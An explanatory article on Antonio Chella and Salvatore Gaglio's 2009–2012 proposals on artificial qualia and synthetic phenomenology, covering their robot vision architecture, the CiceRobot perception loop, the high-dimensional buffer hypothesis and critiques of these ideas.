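# Antonio Chella and Salvatore Gaglio on artificial qualia and synthetic phenomenology

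## What Chella and Gaglio meant by artificial qualia

Machine consciousness is a field between engineering, psychology and philosophy. Its researchers build computer models of conscious minds or ask what it would take for a machine to have one. Between 2009 and 2012, Antonio Chella and Salvatore Gaglio, two computer engineers at the University of Palermo, argued that a particular kind of computation in a robot's visual system could play the part that conscious seeing plays in a person. They called the robot's resulting states "artificial qualia".

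Both came to the subject through vision. Gaglio had co-written a theory of visual perception in 1984, and Chella took a doctorate in 1993 with a thesis on neural networks for robot vision, according to Conscious Robots' profile *Antonio Chella*. In 1997 they and their colleague Marcello Frixione published a "cognitive architecture", a plan of the parts of a robot's software and how they exchange information. The first version dealt with static scenes, and in 2000 they extended it to moving ones. The work on qualia reuses this architecture, with one new component and a new interpretation of what the system does.

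### Qualia, and why a roboticist would take them up

When someone picks up a ripe apple, light reaches the eye, the brain sorts the wavelengths and finds the outline, and the person can say that the apple is red or put it back because of a bruise. A camera and a program can do a fair amount of this. But there is also something it is like for the person to see that red, which philosophers call phenomenal experience. Its felt qualities, such as the redness of the red, are qualia (singular: quale). Kuipers (2005), another roboticist, used nearly the same example and added that people see an apple as an object in the world rather than as a patch of colour on the retina, a distinction that matters for robot vision.

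The philosopher Ned Block contrasted phenomenal consciousness with access consciousness. A person is access-conscious of a bruise if information about it is available for reasoning, action and speech. Engineers have mostly worked on access consciousness. In *On the practical nature of artificial qualia*, Arrabales, Ledezma and Sanchis (2010) wrote that this is because nobody understands phenomenal consciousness well enough to program it, and because there is still plenty to do on machines that seem to work perfectly well without it.

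By 2009, a small community was working on machine consciousness. Gamez (2008), in *Progress in machine consciousness*, listed meetings on the subject going back to 2001 and sorted the research by its aims. Some researchers wanted machines that behave as conscious beings do, others wanted to model the mental abilities that go with consciousness (imagination, emotion, a sense of self), and others copied an architecture that some theory ties to human consciousness. A few hoped to build machines that really have experiences. AISB, the British society for AI research, held a symposium on the subject, with proceedings titled *Next Generation approaches to Machine Consciousness* (2005). Its American counterpart later held a symposium on AI and consciousness, and the contents list from AAAI (2007) includes a paper on why some machines may need qualia and one on CiceRobot, the Palermo group's museum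 guide. Chella also edited a book on artificial consciousness with Riccardo Manzotti. Aleksander, Awret and seven others in the field reviewed it together in *Assessing Artificial Consciousness*.

Artificial qualia also had a practical motive. Calì (2022), in *Philosophical, Experimental and Synthetic Phenomenology*, illustrates it with a robot that has to cross a furnished room. If the robot stores the chairs and desks as lists of properties under categories, it must identify every object by inference, which takes time and does little to guide its movement. If it stores a picture of the room instead, something inside the robot apparently has to look at the picture, and how that thing sees must then be explained too. An account of how a scene can appear to an agent without an inner viewer would be useful to an engineer, whatever its standing in philosophy.

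Arrabales and colleagues add that a robot is much easier to inspect than a brain. A researcher can compare what the robot does with what goes on inside it at each step, and might learn something about natural consciousness by doing so.

Chella and Gaglio's own argument for artificial phenomenology is about performance. They hold that a robot with it does complex tasks better and more precisely than an "unconscious" robot that merely reacts. Researchers can test this claim without first deciding whether the robot feels anything.

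### A state that corresponds to an experience

In *In Search of Computational Correlates of Artificial Qualia*, Chella and Gaglio (2009) take the word "qualia" from the philosopher David Chalmers. They define an artificial quale as a state that in some sense corresponds to the "phenomenal" experience of the robot. They do not hypothesize that the robot truly experiences this state, and they write that they are not interested in whether robots can have real phenomenal experiences. They use the expression "in a somewhat metaphorical sense", which they liken to that of the engineer Igor Aleksander in his book *Impossible Minds* (1996).

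Aleksander later clarified his idea in *Designing Conscious Systems* (2009), which defines a phenomenal state as one that is responsible for a system's behaviour by reflecting the properties of the real world. He built such states out of simple artificial neurons. During training, the network receives a picture made of black and white points, which also fixes the outputs the neurons must learn, so the network's internal state becomes a sampled copy of the scene. The neurons also take input from one another, so the network can hold a learned state, or move on to the next one, after the scene has changed. Aleksander trained a network of 144 by 144 neurons on the steps by which a crow bends a rod into a tool and fetches food from a jar. Given only the opening picture, the network then ran through the remaining steps internally.

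Aleksander calls these states "quasi-phenomenal" because they are a third-person view and explain nothing about first-person experience. He adds that it would be wrong to pretend that a machine described as conscious is conscious in the way a living organism is. Chella and Gaglio adopt both his vocabulary and his caution. Their mechanism is different, since their robot draws its picture from an internal 3D model and then checks that picture against the camera image.

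Chella and Gaglio also use "quale" more loosely than philosophers do. The standard examples are single qualities, like the redness of an apple, but Chella and Gaglio treat qualia as whole experiences, and they take the robot's phenomenal experience to cover everything it sees at a given instant. They also do not keep to the word "state", since they finally identify the experience with a process of reconstruction and matching. Their proposal concerns how a scene as a whole comes to be present to a robot from where it stands, and it does not explain why red looks the way it does.

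Chella and Gaglio do not hold to the disclaimer equally firmly throughout the paper. Some pages after it, they ask whether the robot has "some phenomenal experience" during its tasks, and answer that the matching process "constitutes the phenomenal experience of the robot". They also describe the outcome as "altogether conscious to the robot". Taken alone, these sentences go well beyond metaphor. The stronger reading has a precedent in the group's earlier work. In his review, Gamez wrote that Chella and Irene Macaluso, in a 2006 paper on CiceRobot, linked the comparison of expected and actual perceptions to the presence of real phenomenal states. Still, the disclaimer is part of the definition, and the later sentences use the defined term, so the weaker reading is the fair one. On that reading, the 2009 proposal is a claim about which computation corresponds to experience, and it leaves open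 whether the experience exists.

### What a computational correlate is

The title of the 2009 paper refers to a search for "computational correlates". Chella and Gaglio never define the phrase or use it again in the text, but it was already in use by then.

It comes from neuroscience, where researchers look for the neural correlates of consciousness. Cleeremans (2005), in *Computational correlates of consciousness*, quotes Chalmers's definition of a neural correlate as a minimal neural system *N* whose states map onto states of consciousness, such that a given state of *N* is sufficient, under conditions *C*, for the corresponding conscious state. In the best-known kind of experiment, on binocular rivalry, researchers show a different picture to each eye. The pictures stay the same, but the viewer sees them alternately. By asking the viewer which picture is visible at each moment, researchers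 can find out which brain activity changes with the experience and which follows the unchanging light on the retina.

A computational correlate of consciousness is like a neural correlate, but described without reference to biology. Atkinson, Thomas and Cleeremans (2000) had proposed that a search for computational correlates should complement the search for neural ones. Cleeremans described the task as finding the difference between computations that go with awareness and those that do not. Candidates include the strength or stability of a representation and how far a system integrates its information. Reggia, Katz and Davis (2019), in *Modeling Working Memory To Identify Computational Correlates of Consciousness*, later defined a computational correlate as any aspect of information processing that accompanies conscious cognitive activities but not unconscious ones. If such a correlate exists,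 it could occur in a brain or on a silicon chip, which makes the idea attractive to someone who builds robots.

The second half of that definition is easy to neglect. Some theorists have suggested that conscious states are attractors, which are patterns of activity that a neural network settles into. Reggia and colleagues reply that the spinal cord networks that control movement also appear to settle into attractors, presumably without consciousness. Supporters of the idea therefore have to specify which kind of attractor they mean.

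Reggia and colleagues point out that the word "correlate" neither implies nor precludes causality. Even if the correlation were well established, the computation might produce the experience, or both might depend on something else. A correlation also doesn't explain why there should be any experience at all. Without such an explanation, it is risky to infer that a computation that accompanies experience in people would also be accompanied by experience in a robot.

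A further difficulty with artificial qualia is that there is no independent sign of when an experience is present. A rivalry experiment can correlate the viewer's reports with the brain's activity, but Chella and Gaglio have only the robot's computation, and they decline to assert that any experience exists. They therefore cannot discover a correlation, but they can propose one by analogy, by picking out the process in the robot that most resembles what seems to happen when people see. The 2009 paper is best read as a proposal of this sort.

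### Synthetic phenomenology

Chella and Gaglio replaced "artificial qualia" with "synthetic phenomenology" in the titles of their later papers. Phenomenology, in the tradition of the philosopher Edmund Husserl, is the study of experience as it appears from the first-person point of view. The psychologist J. Scott Jordan coined the term "synthetic phenomenology" at a workshop in Munich in October 1998. According to Calì, Jordan was thinking of synthetic biology, which builds biological functions and systems not found in nature. Synthetic phenomenology would likewise design and build conscious systems on artificial hardware.

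The meaning soon changed. By the time of Gamez's review, people in machine consciousness generally used the term for working out whether an artificial system can have conscious states, and for describing any it has. Igor Aleksander and Helen Morton proposed a test in 2006, which Gamez quotes. To be synthetically phenomenological, a system must contain machinery that represents how the world, and the system itself within it, seem from the system's own point of view. Aleksander and Morton argued that their own design passes this test and that the global workspace, an architecture in which specialised processes compete to broadcast their contents to all the others, does not.

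Their test requires a representation, which an engineer can look for, but the word "seem" raises the question of experience again. If "seem" means only that the machine registers the scene from a certain position, Chella and Gaglio's robot has a good claim to pass, since it draws the view from where it stands and its internal model includes the robot itself. If it means that the machine must experience the scene, inspecting the machinery will not settle whether the robot passes.

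In *Synthetic Phenomenology* (2007), Chrisley and Parthemore distinguished two ideas that others covered with one term. They used "synthetic phenomenality" for any attempt to instantiate, simulate or model phenomenal states in an artefact, and reserved "synthetic phenomenology" for the use of an artificial agent to specify what a conscious experience contains. Not everything in a visual experience can be put into words, and a depiction may convey it better, so they proposed to generate depictions with a robot that perceives and acts. They hoped to describe the experience of a hypothetical organism that the robot models, and the robot need not have any experience of its own.

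Calì reports this distinction differently, applying synthetic phenomenality to agents that only mimic experience and synthetic phenomenology to agents that really have it. Chrisley and Parthemore's own summary does not support that, because they count the instantiation of real phenomenal states as synthetic phenomenality. They distinguish making or modelling an experience from describing its content.

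By that strict standard, most of what Chella and Gaglio did would be synthetic phenomenality. Ron Chrisley soon loosened the standard in a later article, also titled *Synthetic Phenomenology*, which allowed the term to cover any attempt to characterise the phenomenal states that an artefact possesses or models, as well as the use of artefacts to specify such states. In *High-Dimensional Perceptual Signals and Synthetic Phenomenology*, Chella and Gaglio (2011) use the term "in the sense of Chrisley". The broader definition is the one that fits their work, because they characterise states that a robot models. The picture their robot draws also shows an onlooker what the robot is supposed to be seeing. This is close to Chrisley and Parthemore's depictions, but Chella and Gaglio use the picture to explain the robot, not another creature's experience. Taken broadly enough to include all of these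 projects, synthetic phenomenology is the attempt to build, model or describe experiential states using artificial systems.

### The three papers

The first paper appeared in June 2009 in the proceedings of AGI-09, the second Conference on Artificial General Intelligence (pages 192 to 197). In it, Chella and Gaglio identify the robot's phenomenal experience with the process of matching the image it expects against the image from its camera.

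The second is a four-page contribution to a symposium on machine consciousness at the AISB convention in York in April 2011. In it, Chella and Gaglio add that compressing the sensory signal, as robot vision programs usually do, is typical of automatic "unconscious" processing, while a "conscious" process must use the signal's full richness. This at least lets their proposal compare unconscious processing with conscious processing, as the search for correlates requires.

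The longest of the three papers, *Synthetic Phenomenology and High-Dimensional Buffer Hypothesis*, appeared in 2012 in the *International Journal of Machine Consciousness* (volume 4, pages 353 to 365). Chella and Gaglio place a store for the uncompressed signal at the base of the matching process. They discuss the idea first with a simplified set-up for static scenes and then with CiceRobot.

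## The 2009 proposal: experience as a match between expected and actual images

The architecture that Chella and Gaglio reused in 2009 divides the robot's software into "areas", a word they chose to recall the areas of the brain's cortex. The subconceptual area processes sensor data, the linguistic area holds logical statements about the scene, and the conceptual area lies between them. All three run at the same time, and information passes up and down between them. The 2009 paper adds an iconic area, which draws a 2D picture of what the robot should be seeing.

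### From pixels to knoxels

The camera delivers a grid of pixels. Programs in the subconceptual area find edges, contours and textures in the grid and use them to recover the 3D shapes in the scene. The pixels change whenever the lighting or the robot's position does, so the next layer needs a description that depends on neither. Chella, Frixione and Gaglio, in *Conceptual Spaces for Computer Vision Representations*, treat this independence as a minimum requirement.

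They meet it with a conceptual space, an idea of the cognitive scientist Peter Gärdenfors. This is a geometric space in which each dimension is a measurable quality and nearness means similarity. In a space of colours, for example, orange lies nearer to red than to green. Gärdenfors also proposed that a natural category occupies a convex region, so that anything lying between two members of the category is a member too. Chella and Gaglio call a point in their space a knoxel, by analogy with "pixel". In a scene at rest, each knoxel stands for one superquadric, a 3D shape whose surface follows this equation:

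```
x = ax · cos^ε1(η) · cos^ε2(ω)
y = ay · cos^ε1(η) · sin^ε2(ω)
z = az · sin^ε1(η)
```

The angles η and ω work like latitude and longitude on a globe, with η running from −90 to 90 degrees and ω from −180 to 180. Where a sine or cosine is negative, the exponent applies to its absolute value and the result keeps the minus sign. The lengths ax, ay and az set how far the shape extends from its centre along each axis. The exponents ε1 and ε2, called form factors, set how square or round it is. The shape is an ellipsoid if both are 1 and almost a box if both are close to 0. If ε1 is close to 0 and ε2 is 1, the shape is a cylinder, with a square profile and a round horizontal cross-section. Values well above 1 give pointed shapes.

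These five numbers describe a shape but do not say where it is. Three coordinates for its centre and three angles for its orientation bring the total to eleven:

```
k = (ax, ay, az, ε1, ε2, px, py, pz, φ, θ, ψ)
```

For instance, a column four metres tall and sixty centimetres thick could have ax = ay = 0.3, az = 2, ε1 = 0.1 and ε2 = 1, plus six numbers for its position and orientation in the room.

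Chella and colleagues compare two knoxels by adding the distance between their shape numbers to the distance between their placement numbers, with an adjustable weight on each. If shape gets nearly all the weight, two identical columns at opposite ends of a hall count as very similar. The group also found that a single-layer perceptron, a simple neural network that can only separate categories with a flat boundary, could tell boxes, cylinders and spheres apart. This result fits Gärdenfors's idea of convex regions. They list the choice of a suitable distance measure as an open problem. The choice is difficult because their formula mixes lengths, angles and exponents.

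None of the eleven numbers represents colour. Chella and Gaglio mention colour as a possible dimension of a conceptual space, but the space they specify is purely geometric. This is an odd gap in a theory of qualia. The robot's model of a ripe apple would include its size and roundness but not its redness.

Most objects need more than one knoxel. A hammer is a pair {k1, k2}, where k1 is a long thin shape for the handle and k2 a short thick one for the head. The concept "hammer" is the set of all such pairs. Because every knoxel includes a position and an orientation, the pair also specifies that the head sits across the end of the handle. The architecture relied on expectations well before 2009. When the system finds something that could be a handle, a "focus of attention" searches the part of the space where the head should be. The system can also form expectations by association, so after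 many scenes in which a hammer lay near a box, it looks for a box when it finds a hammer.

### Adding motion and language

When an object moves, some of its eleven numbers change over time. Chella and Gaglio assume that people categorise a simple motion as a whole rather than as a series of still frames, so they want a single point to represent both a shape and its motion. They use the discrete Fourier transform, which rewrites a series of values as a constant plus a sum of waves.

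Suppose a ball rolls back and forth along a line, half a metre to either side of a point two metres away, and each round trip takes four seconds. Its position is px(t) = 2 + 0.5 cos(2πt/4). The constant 2 and the wave's amplitude 0.5 can replace the list of positions. If the ball stops, the amplitude falls to zero and only the static description remains.

Doing this for every parameter splits each axis of the conceptual space into several new ones, which Chella and Gaglio describe as an "explosion" of the space. With a constant and three waves per parameter, and two numbers for each wave's size and timing, eleven axes would become 77. The transform treats any stretch of time as one cycle of a repeating pattern, so it needs few waves for a swinging door but many for a visitor who walks straight across the room. *Understanding dynamic scenes* (Chella, Frixione and Gaglio, 2000) had already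 applied a conceptual space to scenes in which people move and interact.

The robot also appears in the space. A "situation" is a set of knoxels present together, such as one for an obstacle and one for the robot approaching it. An "action" is a jump from one situation to another. Each knoxel is marked as perceived or imagined, so the same space can also hold a goal or a danger to avoid.

The linguistic area is a knowledge base written in a formal logic. One part defines general concepts, such as the action `Avoid`, which has a blocked path as its precondition and a free path as its effect. The other part lists facts about the present scene. Chella and Gaglio "anchor" the terms to knoxels, so the meaning of "hammer" is the corresponding set of pairs in the conceptual space. The knowledge base stores only what the robot needs for inference, and the geometric detail stays in the conceptual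 area.

In an earlier account, published in SSAISB's *Proceedings of the Symposium on Next Generation Approaches to Machine Consciousness* (2005), Chella, Frixione and Gaglio wrote that robot consciousness arises in the conceptual area. They followed the linguist Ray Jackendoff, who placed awareness at a level between raw sensation and thought. But the 3D shapes in the conceptual area have no point of view. The model of a column includes its back as well as its front, whereas a person looking at a column sees it from one side. The iconic area supplies that point of view.

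### The perception loop

The iconic area projects the knoxels onto a flat picture, as seen from a given spot. *A Cognitive Robot Architecture Based on 3D Simulator of Robot and Environment* (Chella and Macaluso, 2007) describes an earlier version of the procedure. Whenever the controller sends a command to the robot's motors, it sends a copy to a simulated robot in a 3D model of the museum. The simulated robot's view is the expected image. If it differs from the real robot's camera image, the simulated robot is probably not where the real one is.

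A robot that only counts the turns of its wheels gradually loses track of its position. A single guess could also be badly wrong, since one stretch of a museum may look much like another. The program therefore uses a particle filter, an algorithm that keeps many guesses and drops the poor ones:

1. The program generates a cloud of guesses about the robot's position.
2. For each guess, the iconic area draws the image that the camera should deliver from there.
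3. The program compares the vertical edges in each drawn image with those in the camera image and computes an error.
4. It gives each guess a weight, which is higher when the error is lower.
5. It keeps the guesses with the highest weights and drops the rest.
6. It moves the remaining guesses according to the next motor command, generates new guesses from them, and returns to step 2.

The cycle repeats until the surviving guesses converge on a single moving point.

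Columns and door frames provide long vertical edges, whose positions in the image depend on where the robot stands. Suppose the edge of a column is one metre to the left of the camera's line of sight, and the camera has a focal length of 500 pixels. The edge appears 125 pixels left of centre from four metres away, and 167 pixels left from three metres away. If the robot is four metres away but is guessed to be at three, the edge in the expected image will be 42 pixels out of place. Chella and Macaluso match the edges in the two images by the spatial relations between their midpoints, and take the remaining distortion as the error.

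Chella and Gaglio refer to Chella and Macaluso's *The Perception Loop in CiceRobot, a Museum Guide Robot* (2009) for the mathematics of the weighting. The numbers and weighting rule in the following example are illustrative and do not come from the robot. Each of three guesses has a weight of exp(−error/0.2). Dividing each weight by the sum of the weights, 0.461, gives shares that add up to 1.

| Guess | Error | Weight | Share |
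|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2 | 0.368 | 0.80 |
| B | 0.5 | 0.082 | 0.18 |
| C | 0.9 | 0.011 | 0.02 |

The program drops C and perhaps B. Many particle filters instead pick guesses at random in proportion to their shares, so out of 100 new guesses about 80 would start from A, 18 from B and 2 from C. If the robot then drives forward half a metre, the program moves each remaining guess forward by the same amount, adds new guesses around it and compares the images again.

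The divisor, 0.2 in this example, controls how quickly the filter settles on one guess. With a divisor of 1, the shares would be 0.45, 0.33 and 0.22, and all three guesses would remain plausible for longer, which is safer if the first image is misleading.

Chella and Gaglio illustrate the outcome with a scene from the Archaeological Museum of Agrigento, where CiceRobot gave tours. Once a drawn image matches the camera image, the program highlights the knoxels that produced the drawn image, and the linguistic area describes them in seven assertions. `Free_path(p1)` means that the way is clear. `Armchair(a1)`, `Armchair(a2)` and `Column(c1)` identify two armchairs and a column. `Front_of(robot, a1)`, `Right_of(robot, a2)` and `Left_of(robot, c1)` place one armchair in front of the robot, the other on its right, and the column on its left.

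As Chella and Gaglio describe the filter, its guesses differ only in where the robot stands. The armchairs are already in the model, and the loop works out where the robot is viewing them from. If someone brought in a third armchair overnight, the error might rise for every guessed position from which it was visible, but no guess would include the new chair until the subconceptual area had recovered its shape and added it to the model.

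### The match as experience

Chella and Gaglio propose that this process of reconstruction and matching "constitutes the phenomenal experience of the robot". Two years earlier, Chella and Macaluso had used almost the same words about the reconstruction alone, so the 2009 wording makes the comparison with the camera image part of the experience itself. Chella and Macaluso relied on the psychologist Nicholas Humphrey's distinction between sensations, which are about what is happening to me, and perceptions, which are about what is happening out there. The camera image and the drawn image count as sensations because both show the scene from the robot's position, and the 3D information counts as perception. In *Software Design of an AGI System Based on Perception Loop*, Chella, Cossentino and Seidita go further and place the physical correlate of the robot's experience in the causal processes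 between robot and environment, not in the internal images.

One reason for the 2009 claim is that seeing is active. The robot generates possible views from its own model and uses the camera data to choose among them, rather than simply storing the data. Chella and Gaglio describe phenomenal experience as the stage on which the internal and external flows of information compete for a consistent match. They mention related ideas from Humphrey, the neuroscientist Gerald Edelman and the philosopher Rick Grush, but they present no experimental evidence that human vision works this way, so they are assuming the resemblance to human seeing.

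They also argue that the robot needs no homunculus, the inner observer that a stored picture seems to require. In the perception loop, a comparison routine takes the drawn image as input and returns an error, so nothing else has to view the image. This answers the worry about an endless series of observers, but it would take a further argument to show that using an internal picture in this way amounts to experiencing it.

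The last reason comes from Gestalt psychology, which studies how people perceive organised wholes. Someone looking at an armchair receives light only from the surfaces facing them, but perceives a whole armchair. The robot's knoxels are likewise complete shapes. When the winning image leads back to the knoxels of an armchair, the robot's model contains the whole armchair, including the sides the camera cannot see.

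This similarity is real, but it fits awkwardly with the central claim. The filter matches only visible edges, so the hidden sides, which are in the conceptual area, play no part in the match. If the robot's experience includes whole armchairs, it must include the knoxels as well as the comparison of images. The paper's abstract likewise places the basis of artificial qualia in the conceptual and linguistic areas. Chella and Gaglio never settle exactly where in the architecture the experience begins and ends.

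In the 2009 proposal, CiceRobot's iconic area and particle filter implement a consistency check, an idea that Gaglio had helped to develop 25 years earlier. Chella and Gaglio write that the robot checks its internal model as a whole against the incoming visual data during the matching process, and they credit this idea to *Visual Perception*, a 1984 article by Gaglio, Spinelli and Tagliasco. That article outlined a "generative" theory, in which perception passes through several representations of a scene at different levels of abstraction. The sentence about the check also appears in the 2007 paper by Chella and Macaluso, without a citation of the 1984 article.

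### The real-time limit

In Chella and Gaglio's proposal, the robot has to reconstruct a changing scene in 3D and match it to the camera image in real time. They acknowledged that the computer vision and graphics of 2009 made this possible only for simplified scenes with a few objects and slow motions.

That limit has largely gone. *RayMap3R* (2026) reconstructs moving scenes from streaming video in real time. *DynStream* (2026) handles video of any length, including driving scenes, and takes 315.5 milliseconds per frame on its longest test, or about three frames a second. Drawing the expected images has also become faster, which matters for a filter that needs one for every guess. According to *DLGStream* (2026), earlier neural methods struggled to handle moving scenes in real time even on powerful graphics processors. Researchers then turned to Gaussian splatting, which builds a scene from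 many small, soft-edged blobs and draws it quickly.

Accuracy over long periods is still difficult. *PAS3R* (2026) explains that a system must take in new views quickly without damaging what it has already built, and that abrupt changes of viewpoint often make existing methods lose track of the camera's path and produce inconsistent geometry. Its own method reduces these errors. Moving objects also cause errors. In the comparisons in *DynStream*, methods made for static scenes often produce ghostly or doubled shapes around moving objects, and methods that separate these objects imperfectly from the background can leave traces behind. The *DynStream* method preserves the background better. Blobs and point clouds mostly cover surfaces that the camera has filmed, so a robot would need a further step to fill in the hidden sides of an armchair, which Chella and Gaglio's superquadrics include from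 the start.

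## The 2011 and 2012 proposal: experience needs the full sensory signal

The perception loop of 2009 uses only a small part of the camera's signal. In their next two papers, Chella and Gaglio argued that the rest of the signal also matters for experience.

### The buffer hypothesis

The dimensionality of a signal is how many separate numbers it takes to describe it. A colour image of 640 by 480 pixels has three values per pixel, or 921,600 numbers. A superquadric takes 11. A furnished room might take 20 superquadrics, or 220 numbers, so the model would hold about one number for every 4,200 in the image. Engineers reduce dimensionality because a short description is quicker to process and leaves out whatever the task doesn't need.

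In the abstract of their 2011 paper, Chella and Gaglio say that such reductions are characteristic of automatic "unconscious" processing, while a "conscious" process "must exploit the richness of the perceptual signals coming from the retina". They therefore explore the idea of a buffer that would keep the rich signal available to the visual process.

Neither this paper nor its 2012 successor is openly available in full. The public record consists of the two abstracts and a short paragraph in *Impressions and Links from AISB 2011* by Laub (2011), who heard Chella speak in York and summarises the talk in nearly the same words as the 2011 abstract. These sources don't specify how long the buffer holds a signal, which programs read from it, or whether Chella and Gaglio measured any benefit.

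The "high-resolution buffer" of the 2011 paper became a "high-dimensional buffer" in 2012, and Chella and Gaglio now placed it at the basis of the perception loop. Resolution depends only on how finely the camera divides up the scene, while dimensionality also depends on colours and successive frames. Half a second of colour video at 30 frames a second comes to nearly 14 million numbers.

The 2012 abstract also drops the word "must" and the contrast between "conscious" and "unconscious" processing. It refers instead to "effective phenomenal processes", which "actually exploit the entire richness" of the signal. The 2011 version sets a necessary condition, which a robot that compresses its input fails to meet. The 2012 claim is weaker because it could be describing only the processes that work best.

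A rich signal is not enough in either version. A video recorder stores every frame but does nothing with it. Much therefore depends on what it means to "exploit" the signal, which the abstracts don't define.

Another difficulty is that the retina also compresses the signal. Kuipers (2008), in *Drinking from the firehose of experience*, cites an estimate that a human retina sends the brain about 10 megabits per second, while a single 640 by 480 camera at 30 frames a second produces 221. Kuipers warns that the comparison is not straightforward, since eyes and cameras encode light differently. Still, human vision becomes conscious only after the eye has reduced the signal, so compression alone cannot show that processing is unconscious. Chella and Gaglio's phrase "coming from the retina" suggests that only compression after the eye counts, and they would need to explain why compression within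 the eye does not.

### Chrisley's robot and the objection to it

In their 2011 abstract, Chella and Gaglio oppose synthetic phenomenology "in the sense of Chrisley", which they say mainly analyses simplified signals of small or reduced dimensionality.

Chrisley and Parthemore wanted their robot's depictions to convey what words leave out. "Bob believes that the dog is running", an example from Chrisley's 2009 position statement, *Sensory Augmentation, Synthetic Phenomenology and Interactive Empiricism*, is enough to specify a belief, but no such sentence captures exactly how the running dog looks. Their robot was an Aibo, Sony's robot dog, and they used a model called SEER-3, which Calì describes in some detail:

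1. The robot stands still and scans the scene by moving its head, which carries the camera. Its view is sharpest at the centre.
2. The program maintains expectations about what the camera would register after a given head movement.
3. It compares new input with these expectations, and uses any changes it detects to decide where to point the camera next.
4. SEER-3 draws a map. The position of each mark corresponds to the head movement that would bring that spot to the centre of view, and the mark records the colour sensed or expected there.

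The finished map shows a human observer how the whole scene appears to the robot, including the parts outside its current view. The method draws on Kevin O'Regan and Alva Noë's sensorimotor theory, according to which seeing depends on knowing how sensations would change with movement.

Such a map can be very coarse. Suppose the head turns through 90 degrees and tilts through 40, and the map has one mark for every two degrees in each direction. The map then has 900 marks and 2,700 colour values, about 0.3 percent as many numbers as one camera image. If human experience is as detailed as a photograph, this map omits nearly all of that detail.

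Chrisley could answer that the coarseness comes from the robot rather than the method, since his definition of synthetic phenomenology doesn't limit the number of marks. He could also question the assumption about human experience. Human eyes are also sharp only at the centre, and a person who can check any part of a room by glancing at it may have the impression of a fully detailed room without storing all that detail. If so, a map of expected glances might be closer to human seeing than a buffer full of pixels.

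Calì objects to the method on different grounds. When a square partly covers a disc, people see a whole disc behind the square. The psychologist Gaetano Kanizsa held that this "amodal completion" is separate from memory and expectation. Certain changes to the pattern make the completion disappear, and reversing them restores it, whatever the viewer knows or expects. Calì concludes that a theory of how things look should not be based on expectations. The argument also counts against the perception loop, which bases its expected image on a stored model. It is weaker if "expectation" means an automatic prediction inside the visual system, since Kanizsa's evidence concerns what viewers remember, expect or know.

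### Whether the 2009 model meets the later standard

The 2009 model seems unconscious by the 2011 standard. This assessment comes from comparing the two proposals, and Chella and Gaglio do not make it in either abstract.

Matching edges alone discards nearly everything in the image. If an image contains 20 vertical edges and the program records the midpoint of each, the comparison uses 40 numbers instead of the image's 921,600. Repainting the museum from white to red would not change the error as long as the edges stayed visible. On the 2009 account the match is the robot's experience, so the robot would experience the museum the same way in either color.

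The iconic area draws a complete picture with as many pixels as the camera image, but the picture contains less information than its pixel count suggests. If 220 numbers determine the whole drawing, then only 220 things about it can vary independently, and printing it at a larger size would not make it richer.

To use the full signal, the robot needs an internal model that can predict colour, texture and lighting as well as shape. Adding a buffer on the camera's side of the comparison would not be enough. If the program compared every pixel, the camera image might show a worn leather armchair with a shadow across the seat, while the iconic area would show a smooth shape with no colour. The two would disagree almost everywhere, even with the robot in exactly the right place. The blobs used in Gaussian splatting come closer to what is needed than superquadrics do, because they carry colour.

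The architecture still needs compression, because the robot needs short descriptions to recognise an armchair and to state that it is on the right. The later hypothesis makes most sense if the rich signal stays available at a lower level while the conceptual and linguistic areas work with summaries of it.

### Searching in more dimensions

Chella and Gaglio admit that high-dimensional vectors pose "obvious computational problems", but add that more dimensions "could be a boon when searching for global minima". Such a search adjusts numbers to find the global minimum, the point where an error is smallest. It can get stuck at a local minimum, where the error is smaller than at nearby points but not the smallest overall, if it only makes small changes that reduce the error.

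The abstract does not explain how extra dimensions would help. One possibility is that they open a way around the obstacle. The following function is an illustration and does not come from Chella and Gaglio:

```
F(x, y) = (x² + y² − 1)² + 0.3x
```

The first term is zero on a circle of radius 1 and larger everywhere else, so it forms a circular trough around a central hump. The second term tilts the trough down towards the left.

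Suppose first that y is fixed at 0, so the search can only move along a straight line across the trough. If it starts on the right, it settles near x = 0.96, where F is about 0.29. The lowest point on the line is near x = −1.04, where F is about −0.31, but a downhill search can't reach it from the right because it would have to climb over the hump, where F reaches about 1.01.

If y can vary, the point near x = 0.96 is a saddle instead of a dip, because F still curves upwards along x but curves downwards along y. After even a tiny nudge in y, the search slides around the trough, passes near (0, 1), where F is 0, and reaches the minimum near x = −1.04. The search can now go around the hump, which is still the same height.

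This works because y is one of the numbers the search can change. A richer image does not necessarily add another. If the robot only needs to find its position, the unknowns are two coordinates and a heading, whether the program compares 40 edge measurements or 921,600 pixel values. The extra values change the shape of the landscape but do not add a dimension to the search.

They may still make the search easier. For example, an edge matcher can't distinguish two alcoves with identical columns, but a red poster in one of them would make them distinguishable. They may also make the search harder. On striped wallpaper, a guess that is off by exactly one stripe matches nearly as well as the right one, so every stripe adds a new dip in the matching error.

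The argument fits better if the robot must also find the shapes, colours and lighting of the scene, because these are further unknowns. But the number of guesses then rises quickly. Trying ten values for each of three numbers takes 1,000 guesses, and trying ten for each of the 11 numbers in one superquadric takes 100 billion. This matters for CiceRobot's particle filter, which tests many guesses and does not follow the slope. A method that follows the slope would be more likely to benefit from a saddle.

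### Rich signals and vivid experience

Kuipers had already connected experience with the amount of incoming data. He calls the sensory stream a "firehose" because two colour cameras alone produce over 440 megabits per second, far more than a program can store or reason about. His solution is a set of "trackers". One end of a tracker points to a region of the stream, such as the patch of pixels that shows a pedestrian, and follows it. The other end keeps an up-to-date symbolic description of the pedestrian's position and shape.

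On this view, an experience is vivid because it carries a lot of information. Looking at an apple is more vivid than remembering it, and remembering it is more vivid than reading the word "apple", which takes only a few dozen bits. The detail also helps a robot interpret its surroundings, because the more data it can check a guess against, the sooner it can reject a wrong one. This is probably the best practical argument for Chella and Gaglio's buffer.

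Kuipers does not go as far as Chella and Gaglio. He thinks that any processing applied to the whole stream must be simple and local. He also thinks that the impression of seeing everything in equal detail is an illusion, which trackers sustain by giving quick access to any part of the stream. He tries to explain why some experiences are more vivid than others, but says plainly that he has not explained why experience feels like anything at all.

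In the 2025 conference paper *Tackling the Pretty Hard Problem*, Schubert points out that a single pure note or a whiff of hydrogen sulphide can be as vivid as a visual scene, although it carries much less information. If he is right, high dimensionality may help explain what is distinctive about seeing, but it cannot be a general condition for experience.

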